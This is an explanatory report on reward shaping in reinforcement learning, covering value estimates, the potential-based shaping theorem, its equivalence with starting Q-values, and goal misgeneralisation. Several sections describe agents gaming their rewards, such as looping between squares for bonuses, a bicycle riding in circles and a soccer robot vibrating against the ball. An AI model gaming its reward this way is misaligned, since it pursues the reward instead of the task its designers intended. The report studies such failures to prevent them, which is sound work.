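# Reward shaping: its effects on learned goals and learning speed

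## Rewards, value estimates and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. Nobody shows it the right action, so the reward is its only evidence of how well it is doing.

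Reward shaping means adding extra reward to a task, usually to make the agent learn faster. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may act for a very long time before it receives any, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. The risk is that the agent ends up pursuing the smaller rewards. A designer can also leave the reward alone and give the same help by changing the agent's predictions of future reward. This report examines how each of these interventions affects the speed of learning and the goal that the agent ends up with.

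### A corridor with one reward

In a simple example, four squares labelled A, B, C and G lie in a row. The agent starts on A and can move left or right. Moving left from A hits a wall, so the agent stays on A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

The state is the square the agent is on. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A policy may involve chance, as in "go right nine times out of ten."

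The agent's training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.9 in the corridor. From C, one step right gives a return of 1. From B, the same reward comes one step later and counts for 0.9, and from A it counts for 0.81. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go right everywhere, so the optimal values of C, B and A are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

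The agent does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. A value estimate is its learned prediction of the return, either from a state or from a particular action in a state; the second kind has the name Q-value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long technical overview of the field, explains why both exist. State values alone do not settle what to do, because an agent would also have to know where each action leads. With Q-values it can simply take the action with the larger number. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than what the policy does there on average. For the optimal policy in the corridor, the numbers are these:

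| State | Value | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

A common way to learn such numbers is to check each prediction against the next one. After every step the agent computes

error = r + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

where V is its current estimate, and G, where nothing further can happen, has value 0. This quantity is the temporal-difference error. The agent then moves its estimate for the present state by some fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

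Suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the agent walks straight to G in every episode. In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error, because both the prediction and the result are 0. The step from C to G produces an error of 1, so the estimate for C becomes 1. In the second episode, the step from B to C produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the estimate for B becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for A becomes 0.81, as the effect of the reward moves back one square per episode.

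That assumes the agent keeps finding G, which is the harder part. An agent that moves at random from A takes 12 steps on average to reach G for the first time, although the shortest path takes 3. With thirty squares in front of G, the average is 930. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward and notes that it arises even when the reward function is correct.

Many agents split the work between two parts. The actor holds the policy and chooses the actions, and the critic estimates value. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others. It might seem that the critic must therefore learn Q-values as well as state values, but the temporal-difference error does the job by itself. As *Autotuning PID control using Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it, the error is an unbiased estimator of the advantage, so the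 critic need only learn the values of states. The corridor bears this out. With correct values, a step left from B gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, exactly the advantage in the table. (With a half-trained critic the figure is off by however much the critic is off.)

The same terms apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward is typically 0 until the response is complete, and the discount factor is commonly 1. Generating a response is therefore like moving through a corridor of hundreds or thousands of squares with a single reward at the far end.

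### Two places for the same hint

A designer knows something about the corridor that the agent doesn't: nearer to G is better. There are two places to put that knowledge.

The designer can change the reward, for example by adding 0.5 for every step to the right. With all estimates at 0, the first step from A to B then produces an error of 0.5 instead of 0, so the agent can start learning before it has ever reached G.

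The designer can instead leave the reward as it was and start the value estimates at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 rather than 0, with Q-values to match. Rougher guesses would also work, as long as the Q-value for going right is larger than the Q-value for going left. An agent that takes the action with the larger Q-value then goes right from its first step.

The bonus changes the reward r, and the head start changes the value estimate V in the same formula. Their later effects differ because training keeps correcting V but never corrects r.

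This is easiest to see when the designer is wrong, for example in thinking that the corridor is reversed and G lies beyond A. If the mistake is in the starting estimates, the agent goes left, hits the wall, receives 0, and lowers its estimate for going left on A. With a learning rate of 1, each bump cuts that estimate by a tenth. Going right soon has the higher estimate, and the agent then learns from what happens when it goes right. If the mistake is in the reward, as a bonus of 0.5 for every choice of left, experience never corrects it. An agent that stays on A and walks into the wall forever collects a discounted total of 5, while the trip to G is worth 0.81, so walking into the wall is optimal under the reward the designer set.

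Experience doesn't always correct a wrong value estimate. An agent that starts with too low an estimate for a good action may never try it, which is why most agents act at random some of the time. Also, not all added rewards change what the agent should learn, since bonuses of one particular form provably leave the best policy unchanged. Still, a common piece of advice in the field is that the reward should express what the designer wants done, and that hints about how to do it should go in the starting policy or the starting value estimates.

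An agent that learns without a critic has no value estimates to adjust. Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods dominate current language model training.

### Three meanings of "the agent's goal"

Ask what the goal of the corridor agent is, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

The agent's "goal" could mean its reward function, which gives 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. This is the usual sense in reinforcement learning. The field has a "reward hypothesis", the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". That is a fair point, but also a large concession, since the hypothesis could then be false under some definitions.

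The learned goal could be the policy that is optimal for the reward function, but that policy also depends on the discount factor. Murphy works through a small grid world, very like the corridor, using the same reward function at several discount factors. At 0.9, the agent does best by taking the shortest path. At 1, all the Q-values are equal because every route that eventually reaches the goal is worth the same, however long it takes. At 0, only the last step before the goal matters, and anywhere further back all actions are equally good. Different reward functions can also have the same optimal policy, as when the reward for entering G is 10 instead of 1.

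The learned goal could also be what the trained agent pursues in situations that its training did not contain. Training covers only squares A, B and C. If the agent keeps its estimates in a table with one entry per square, it has no entries for a different corridor, and its behaviour there is arbitrary. A neural network computes its output from whatever picture it receives, so it produces an output for every corridor, including ones with a different layout. That output depends on which features of the training corridor the network came to rely on, and neither the reward function nor the optimal policy for the training corridor determines which features those are.

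Most proofs about reward shaping concern optimal policies, but most safety worries are about how a trained agent behaves in new situations. A theorem that a certain bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged applies to that behavior only to the extent that training finds an optimal policy and covered those situations. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "goal" for both.

Learned goals are harder to identify than reward functions, which are written out as code. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a behavioural definition, under which an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing that task well. The agent doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it, so several goals usually fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that walks from A to G is consistent with both "reach G" and "go right", and only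 a new situation can distinguish the two.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) turn a similar idea into a calculation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They calculate whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is optimising some reward function or if it is following a fixed rule with no aim. They tested this in a small grid world by moving the goal. By their calculation, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and a policy that got stuck was goal-directed with probability of about 0.07. They concede that the method needs a prior over possible goals, which is hard to choose, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

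A competing view is that a goal should be something inside the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes internally represented goals, which include both explicitly learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role. This view and the behavioural one could lead to different conclusions about the same agent. "Learned goal" is most useful in the behavioural sense, because an experimenter can test for such a goal by changing the environment and observing the agent, but testing in a single new situation rarely rules out all but one candidate goal.

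### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can do the wrong thing even when its reward is correct. Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend, because the reward is flawed. The bonus of 0.5 for each step right is enough to cause it. From C, the agent can enter G for 1.5 and end the episode, or it can step back to B and forward to C repeatedly, which is worth about 2.37, so it never enters G. Goal misgeneralisation is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation, although the training reward was correct. Suppose the bonus is removed, the agent sees a picture of the corridor, and a lamp hangs over G throughout training. After training, the lamp is moved to A, and the agent walks to it and stays there. Its goal, "go to the lamp", is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal.

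Langosco and colleagues, who also trained agents that ran past a coin to the end of a video-game level, distinguish exploiting a bad reward from goal misgeneralisation by the agent's score on the reward that trained it, which is high in the first case and low in the second. Goal misgeneralisation also requires competent behaviour, so if the agent had jittered on the spot when the lamp moved, that would have been a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting.

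*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together, when a designer specifies the objective imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it. The online essay *Reward Function Design* warns that several of these terms have conflicting definitions, and it treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as near-synonyms. It also links goal misgeneralisation to the critic, which learns to estimate value. An agent that makes plans weighs them by these estimates, because the reward function cannot score a plan until it has been carried out. Outside the training situations, the estimates and the reward can differ.

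Shaping complicates the test of whether an agent scores high or low, because there are now two rewards to score it against. The agent that shuttles between B and C scores very well on the reward that includes the bonus and gets nothing on the reward for entering G. It is hacking the first reward, but someone who looked only at the second would conclude that it had learned the wrong goal under a good reward.

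## Proofs about which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. They added a reward for riding towards that place. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation that riding away from the goal carried no penalty. The agent therefore gained reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

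Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, tells the bicycle story with a bonus for balancing, which doesn't match the original account. Parr also describes a robot soccer case where the natural reward is for scoring goals and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The agent then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

The corridor agent failed in the same way when it shuttled between B and C for its bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1 for each step towards G, with the discount factor still at 0.9. Walking from A to G then earns 1, 1 and 2, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Stepping from A to B and back forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of about 5.26, so the agent gets a higher return by never reaching G.

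An obvious fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent retreats, but it is hard to know how much to subtract when later rewards are discounted.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by giving every state a number, its potential, written Φ. The designer may choose the potentials freely, and a sensible choice is higher the more promising a state looks. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is then

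F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that adding a reward of this form never changes the set of optimal policies, a property with the name policy invariance. (The online notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version, from 1975.)

In the corridor, let the potentials be 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for G. The shaping rewards on the way to G are

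A to B: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

B to C: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8

C to G: 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2

The penalty of 2 for reaching the goal only cancels the shaping rewards earned on the way there. The discounted shaping rewards sum to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−2) = 0, so the walk is still worth 0.81. The loop between A and B now earns 0.9 on the way out and −1 on the way back, so its discounted sum is also 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.

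To see why this always works, let the agent visit states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁). The second, multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), and the two cancel. The terms in s₂ cancel in the same way, and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps only the two ends are left:

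−Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

The second term is 0 if the episode ends in a state with potential 0. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 because γᵀ does. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state the agent started in.

This holds for every path, so it holds for the average over paths too. From a fixed start, every policy's return shifts by the same constant. If the agent starts on B, whose potential is 1, the numbers are these:

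| Behaviour from B | Task return | Shaping total | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to C, right to G | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Left to A, then right to G | 0.729 | −1 | −0.271 |
| Back and forth between B and C for ever | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The ranking of all policies, including the bad ones, stays the same. Klassen concludes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.05 short of the best task return.

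With discounting, a loop can earn shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so Parr's summary that "loops earn nothing" applies only to the case without discounting. If the potential is minus the distance to G, then A, B, C and G have potentials −3, −2, −1 and 0. Stepping from A to B earns 1.2 and stepping back loses 0.7, so one circuit earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and looping for ever earns 3. Walking to G and bumping into the wall for ever also earn 3 in shaping reward, but only the walk earns a further 0.81 from the original reward.

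Klassen proves the theorem through Q-values instead. An optimal Q-value equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted best Q-value after it. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange, and the result is the same equation for the shaped reward. Each optimal Q-value therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the action. With the first set of potentials, going right from B falls from 0.9 to −0.1 and going left falls from 0.729 to −0.271, and the gap of 0.171 stays. (A close relative of this is the proof by Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that the potentials could equally well serve as starting Q-values.)

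Klassen's algebra also suggests an ideal potential, which is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor, these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every step to the right then earns a total reward of 0, and a step to the left earns −0.081, −0.171 or −0.19, which are the advantages the agent would otherwise have to learn. Nobody knows the optimal values before solving the task, so in practice the designer has to guess them.

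### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The second half of the theorem is that any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment, according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which never changes the best policy.

The argument works by building an environment in which the bonus changes the best policy. In a simple example, a state X has two routes to the end of the episode, one direct and one through Y. A potential-based bonus adds up to the same total on both. If the bonus is instead 1 for every step forwards, the direct route earns 1 and the detour earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 after discounting. If the task itself pays 0.45 more for the direct route, half the difference between those bonuses, the direct route is better for the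 task, but with the bonus it is worth 1.45 and the detour is worth 1.9.

The construction works against any bonus that differs between two such routes. A bonus that never differs in this way is potential-based. Defining each state's potential as minus the bonus for going straight from that state to the end gives the formula for F.

This half of the result doesn't imply that a plain bonus will mislead the agent in the designer's own environment. In the corridor, a bonus for each step towards G is harmless as long as it stays below about 0.27, because shuttling between B and C is then worth less than entering G. Parr suggests balancing the rewards in this way but calls it tricky in practice. The corridor illustrates the difficulty, since raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the safe limit to about 0.02. A designer who doesn't know the environment well can't calculate such limits.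 In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues qualify the claim in the same way, saying that the form is necessary given no knowledge of how the environment behaves. *Reward Shaping* adds that the 1999 proof also assumes something about which transitions are possible, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 from weaker assumptions.

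Harutyunyan and colleagues tested plain bonuses on two tasks. On a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the far corner, they gave an agent a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes it got worse at reaching the goal, because it learned that it could collect the bonus by going round in circles. In the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a plain bonus for pushing the cart in the direction of the lean did much less damage, since the aim is to keep going for as long as possible and loops do no harm. Even so, the bonus changed the optimal policies. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright gets no bonus, so the best behaviour at the task was no longer the best under the reward.

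Other reward changes also leave the best policy unchanged, given more assumptions. Bahrpeyma describes several that Forbes and colleagues developed for novelty bonuses, which designers often use to encourage exploration by rewarding visits to unfamiliar states. One method subtracts every bonus, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends, so that the total no longer depends on what the agent did. This method requires episodes to end. Another drops that requirement and uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus at each step, so that actions that are bad for the task stay worse than good ones. On the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, this second method kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than having no bonus. The second method's guarantee depends on how training converges, which is hard to check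 in advance.

### Which changes preserve what

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask more generally which changes to a reward function leave a given result computed from it unchanged. They came to this question from reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from data, such as an expert's demonstrations, and many reward functions fit the data equally well. That ambiguity is harmless if all those reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

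In their framework, if a change of reward leaves some quantity unchanged, it also leaves unchanged everything that one can calculate from that quantity. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of a state and all its Q-values by the same Φ(s), so the advantages, which are the Q-values minus the state's value, stay the same. So does anything calculated from the advantages, such as the Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β is a positive number. An agent with this policy makes mistakes, but it makes a mistake less often the more expected reward that mistake loses.

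In the corridor, three changes of reward compare as follows:

| Quantity | Potential-based shaping | Reward times 10 | Penalty of 1 for each step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Change | Change | Change |
| Advantages | Same | Change | Change |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Ranking of all policies | Same | Same | Changes |
| Optimal policy | Same | Same | Same |

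Multiplying the reward by 10 makes the Boltzmann-rational agent more decisive. With β at 1, its chance of going right from B rises from 54% to 85%. The penalty for stepping left preserves the optimal policy only because that policy never goes left in this corridor. The penalty might fail in a corridor with a bend. Skalse and colleagues set out to describe all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task, a larger set than the changes that do so in every task.

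The last two rows matter for agents that fall short of optimal, as trained agents generally do. In separate work, Skalse and other co-authors call a proxy reward unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the expected return on the proxy while lowering the expected return on the true reward. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because the two returns always rise and fall together. The penalty for steps left is not, although it preserves the optimal policy. An agent that bumps into the wall 99 times out of 100 on A but otherwise heads for G earns about 0.07 on the task, while one that shuttles between B and C forever earns 0. With the penalty added, their returns are about −9.0 and −4.3 respectively, so training that moves the agent from the first policy to the second would look like progress.

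Very few proxies pass this test. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible steps, of the step's reward times how often the policy takes it, with later steps counting for less. An agent that may randomise its actions can adjust those frequencies slightly in many directions. If the directions that improve return differ between two rewards, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other. When all policies, including randomised ones, are available, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same expected return. A bonus that isn't potential-based may leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular environment, but it will usually reward some changes that lower the true return.

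### Conditions on the potentials

The theorem has conditions that are easy to break in a line of code.

The discount factor in the shaping reward has to match the one in the task. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the corridor, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0, the walk to G is then worth 1.09, but going to B and shuttling between B and C forever is worth 1.47. Leaving out the discount adds a tenth of the potential of each square the agent enters to its reward. The agent keeps getting this extra reward while it moves between B and C, and stops getting it when it reaches G.

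States that end the episode need a potential of 0. Suppose the designer gives every square the same potential, −10, which should make no difference. Each step then earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. If G also has potential −10, walking to G is worth 3.52 and never finishing is worth 10, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal. If G has potential 0, the last step earns 10 instead of 1, so the walk is worth 10.81 and finishing is better by 0.81. Bahrpeyma attributes this condition to later work and not to the 1999 theorem, whose classical form concerns tasks that never end. He also warns that when a program learns the potentials, nothing guarantees that the final potential will be 0, so the designer has to set it to 0.

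The potential must also be 0 when a time limit ends the episode, or at least be the same whatever the agent did. Otherwise, if episodes in the corridor stop after four steps, an agent that goes right, right, left, right ends on C and keeps 0.6561 × 2 = 1.31 in shaping reward, more than the 0.81 for reaching G.

In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay bounded. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the squares of an endless corridor have potentials that start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 from each square to the next. Walking forwards earns a shaping reward of 0 at every step. Standing still on the first square earns −0.1 a step, or −1 in total after discounting, so the shaping reward favours walking even if the task's own reward is the same either way. A fixed potential on a finite number of states can't grow like this. If γ is 1, discounting doesn't shrink the last term, and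 Klassen assumes instead that every policy eventually reaches a final state with potential 0.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is allowed, as Harutyunyan and colleagues report, provided that each potential carries the time at which it applies:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent was in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the same one that was added when it arrived. Suppose the designer raises the potential of B from 1 to 3 just after the agent has arrived there. The agent received 0.9 × 1 on arrival, so the program should subtract 1 when it leaves. If the program subtracts 3, the discounted shaping rewards on the walk from A to G add up to −1.8 instead of 0. If the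 designer had cut the potential from 3 to 1, the same mistake would make them add up to 1.8, rewarding the agent for having been on B when the potential changed.

Bahrpeyma argues that whether a changing potential preserves the optimal policies depends on what determines the potential. It does preserve them if it follows a schedule that the designer fixes in advance, or if it depends on a running summary of experience, such as a count of visits, that is treated as part of the state. The case is harder when the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, as in several popular methods. One can still prove a kind of invariance, but only for an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's internal variables, and Bahrpeyma argues that this doesn't amount to preserving the optimal policies of the original task.

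Published proofs in this area have contained errors. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any bonus into a potential that changes over time, by learning a second value function alongside the first, and argued that it preserved the optimal policy. In their grid experiment, an agent using the method learned much faster than one without advice. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and by experiment, that the method can change the optimal policy.

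Many modern training systems keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly, and the potentials may change between uses. If the program then updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the one it left, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. If it recomputes both from the current potentials, the result is ordinary potential-based shaping, but with a new shaping reward after every revision, so the agent works through a series of different problems that share the same best policies. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko in which a model that handles images and text supplies the potentials. They claim that the method leaves the best policy unchanged, but they don't make clear how they recompute stored steps, and Bahrpeyma treats the claim as unverified.

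If the shaping reward keeps changing, so do the returns that a learned critic is trained to predict, which causes a related problem. The theorem is about the task and holds whatever the critic does, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic's predictions will adjust quickly enough to stay accurate.

Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation, which rescales rewards into a convenient range, among the places where guarantees and practice often diverge. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number is safe. Subtracting the average reward is unsafe in a task that ends, because it shifts every step's reward by the same amount and so changes the value of finishing. Clipping is worse because it can make a loop more valuable than finishing. With potentials of 0, 10, 20 and 0, clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 makes the rewards for the three steps to G 1, 1 and −1, and shuttling between B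 and C is again worth more than finishing (1.47 against 1.09).

### What the theorem leaves open

These proofs don't cover how fast the agent learns. Parr points out that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the designer has the corridor backwards and sets the potentials to 2, 1, 0 and 0. Walking from A to G is still optimal, with a return of −1.19 against −2 for bumping into the wall forever. But the first step towards G gives a reward of −1.1 and each bump gives only −0.2, so the immediate rewards favour staying at the wall until the agent learns to look ahead. Adding a constant to the potentials makes no difference to the theorem, but Bahrpeyma reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that it measurably improved learning with neural networks.

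The same example shows a limit of the theorem for agents whose training stops early. The theorem lets us calculate an agent's task return exactly from its shaped return. But it doesn't determine which policy the agent will have when training stops, and changing the potentials can change that policy.

The theorem also assumes that the task reward is given and correct. Bahrpeyma contrasts this with training language models on human preferences, where a learned reward stands in for an objective that nobody has written down. That training has no separate task reward, so one can't ask whether the optimal policy for it stays the same.

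When several policies are optimal, the theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but it doesn't determine which one the agent learns. On an open grid with many shortest paths to the goal, for example, high potentials along one edge will tend to draw the agent along that edge. This matters most outside training, where an agent that heads for G and one that heads for the lamp above it can act differently. In training, both take the same steps and earn the same return, with or without shaping, so the theorem doesn't determine which of the two training produces.

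## Proofs comparing shaped rewards with changed value estimates

The corridor agent could receive its hint as extra reward or through its initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that the two methods have exactly the same effect if the extra reward is potential-based and the agent keeps its Q-values in a table.

### Identical updates from identical experience

The proof compares two Q-learning agents. After every step, each agent computes a temporal-difference error for the action it just took, using the best Q-value in the next state as that state's value. The shaped agent starts with all its Q-values at 0 and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the task reward. The head-start agent receives only the task reward, but its Q-values in each state start at that state's potential, Φ(s).

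In the corridor, let the potentials again be 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for G, with a learning rate of 1. On the first walk from A to G, the two agents compute these errors:

| Step | Shaped agent | Head-start agent |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 0 + 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to G | 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1 |

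The general proof is by induction. Suppose that so far the two tables have changed by the same amounts, so that each entry of the head-start agent's table is still Q(s, a) + Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is the shaped agent's entry. Both agents now take action a in state s and arrive in s′. Their errors are

shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

head start: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

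where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for all of them, it can move outside the maximum, and the two lines are then equal. The tables change by the same amount again, and the argument carries over to the next step.

This assumes that both agents have the same experience, which requires them to choose the same actions. After the first walk, the shaped agent rates going right from C at −1 and going left at 0, while the head-start agent rates them at 1 and 2, so both rate left 1 higher than right. Wiewiora calls a policy "advantage-based" if it depends only on such differences, and shows that the two agents then choose each action with the same probability. Almost all policies in use are advantage-based, including always taking the highest-rated action, doing so with occasional random moves, and the Boltzmann rule.

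(Both agents now prefer to step back from C, although they have just reached the goal from there. The potential of 2 was too high for C, and the step to G lowered only the estimate for going right. The equivalence covers the harm that a bad potential does as well as the help that a good one gives.)

Wiewiora extends the result to other algorithms that learn from temporal-difference errors, such as Sarsa, which uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. For tasks with separate, countable states, he recommends setting the starting Q-values instead of using shaping rewards. An argument that extra reward endangers an agent's goal but changed starting Q-values don't would therefore have to concern another form of reward or another kind of agent.

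### Where the equivalence stops

An agent might choose each action with a probability proportional to its Q-value. After the first walk, the shaped agent's Q-values on B are 0.8 for right and 0 for left, so it would always go right. The head-start agent's Q-values are 1.8 for right and 1 for left, so it would go right only 64% of the time. This rule depends on the Q-values themselves, not just the differences between them, so the theorem about action choices doesn't cover it.

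The final state must have a potential of 0 here too. Q-learning programs normally fix the value of a finished episode at 0, so the head-start agent cannot include a potential of 5 for G in its initial values. If G had that potential, the shaped agent's error on the last step would be 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, while the head-start agent's error would still be −1.

Potentials that change during training are another exception, because a designer sets starting values only once. If the designer revises the potentials between episodes, they would also have to add the same revision to every entry in the head-start agent's table to keep the two agents equivalent.

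Neural networks are the most important exception today. All of a network's estimates depend on the same weights, so a designer can't set one estimate without changing others, and training the network in advance to output the potentials only approximates them. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help here, since the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's own representation can't express.

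The equivalence fails for networks only if the designer builds Φ into the network's initial weights. The program can instead compute each Q-value as Φ(s) plus the network's output, keeping Φ fixed. The network's output then corresponds to the shaped agent's Q-values, and the errors match by the same algebra. The fixed term doesn't change how the weights respond to an error, so the equivalence holds.

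### The same comparison for policy gradients

Policy-gradient agents adjust their action probabilities directly, according to estimated advantages. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note that potential-based shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged under any policy.

The agent only has estimates of the values, so its critic has to shift as well. Suppose an unshaped agent's critic has the correct values for the corridor, so a step left from B gives an error of −0.171. The shaped agent's correct values are lower by the potentials, at 0.81, −0.1 and −1. The step left earns a shaping reward of −1, so the error is the same: −1 + 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 = −0.171. Once both critics are accurate, shaping makes no difference to the actor.

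Shaping does make a difference before that. If both critics start at 0, the errors on the first walk are 0.9, 0.8 and −1 for the shaped agent, and 0, 0 and 1 for the unshaped agent. If the unshaped critic starts at the potentials instead, the unshaped agent has the same errors as the shaped one, which is Wiewiora's result for an agent with a critic.

Shaping does less for an agent without a critic. The agent's discounted shaped rewards from state s onwards add up to the ordinary return minus Φ(s). Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, is a standard way to reduce noise in policy gradients. Suppose the agent on B chooses left or right with equal probability and then walks straight to G. The standard update moves the policy towards the chosen action by half the return that followed. Without shaping, going right moves the policy 0.45 towards right, and going left moves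 it 0.36 away from right. With shaping, the returns are −0.1 and −0.271, so going right moves the policy 0.05 away from right, and going left moves it 0.14 towards right. The average move is about 0.04 towards right in both cases, but the individual moves vary much less with shaping. A badly chosen potential would make them vary more than without shaping.

Some agents without critics credit every action with the return of the whole episode. The potentials then add only −Φ of the starting state to that return, whatever the agent did, so even an excellent potential doesn't help identify which step was good.

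Schulman and colleagues also use the comparison in the other direction. If the potential is the critic's own estimate V, the shaped reward for a step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference error. An agent that learns from these errors is therefore already shaping its own reward, with its critic as the potential. Their method, generalised advantage estimation, adds up the errors with an extra discount λ between 0 and 1:

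advantage estimate = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the error for the present step, δ₁ the error for the next, and so on. If λ is 1, the critic's estimates cancel as potentials do, leaving the actual return minus V(s). The critic's mistakes then do no harm on average, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on everything later in the episode. If λ is 0, only the first error counts, which reduces the noise but lets the critic's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

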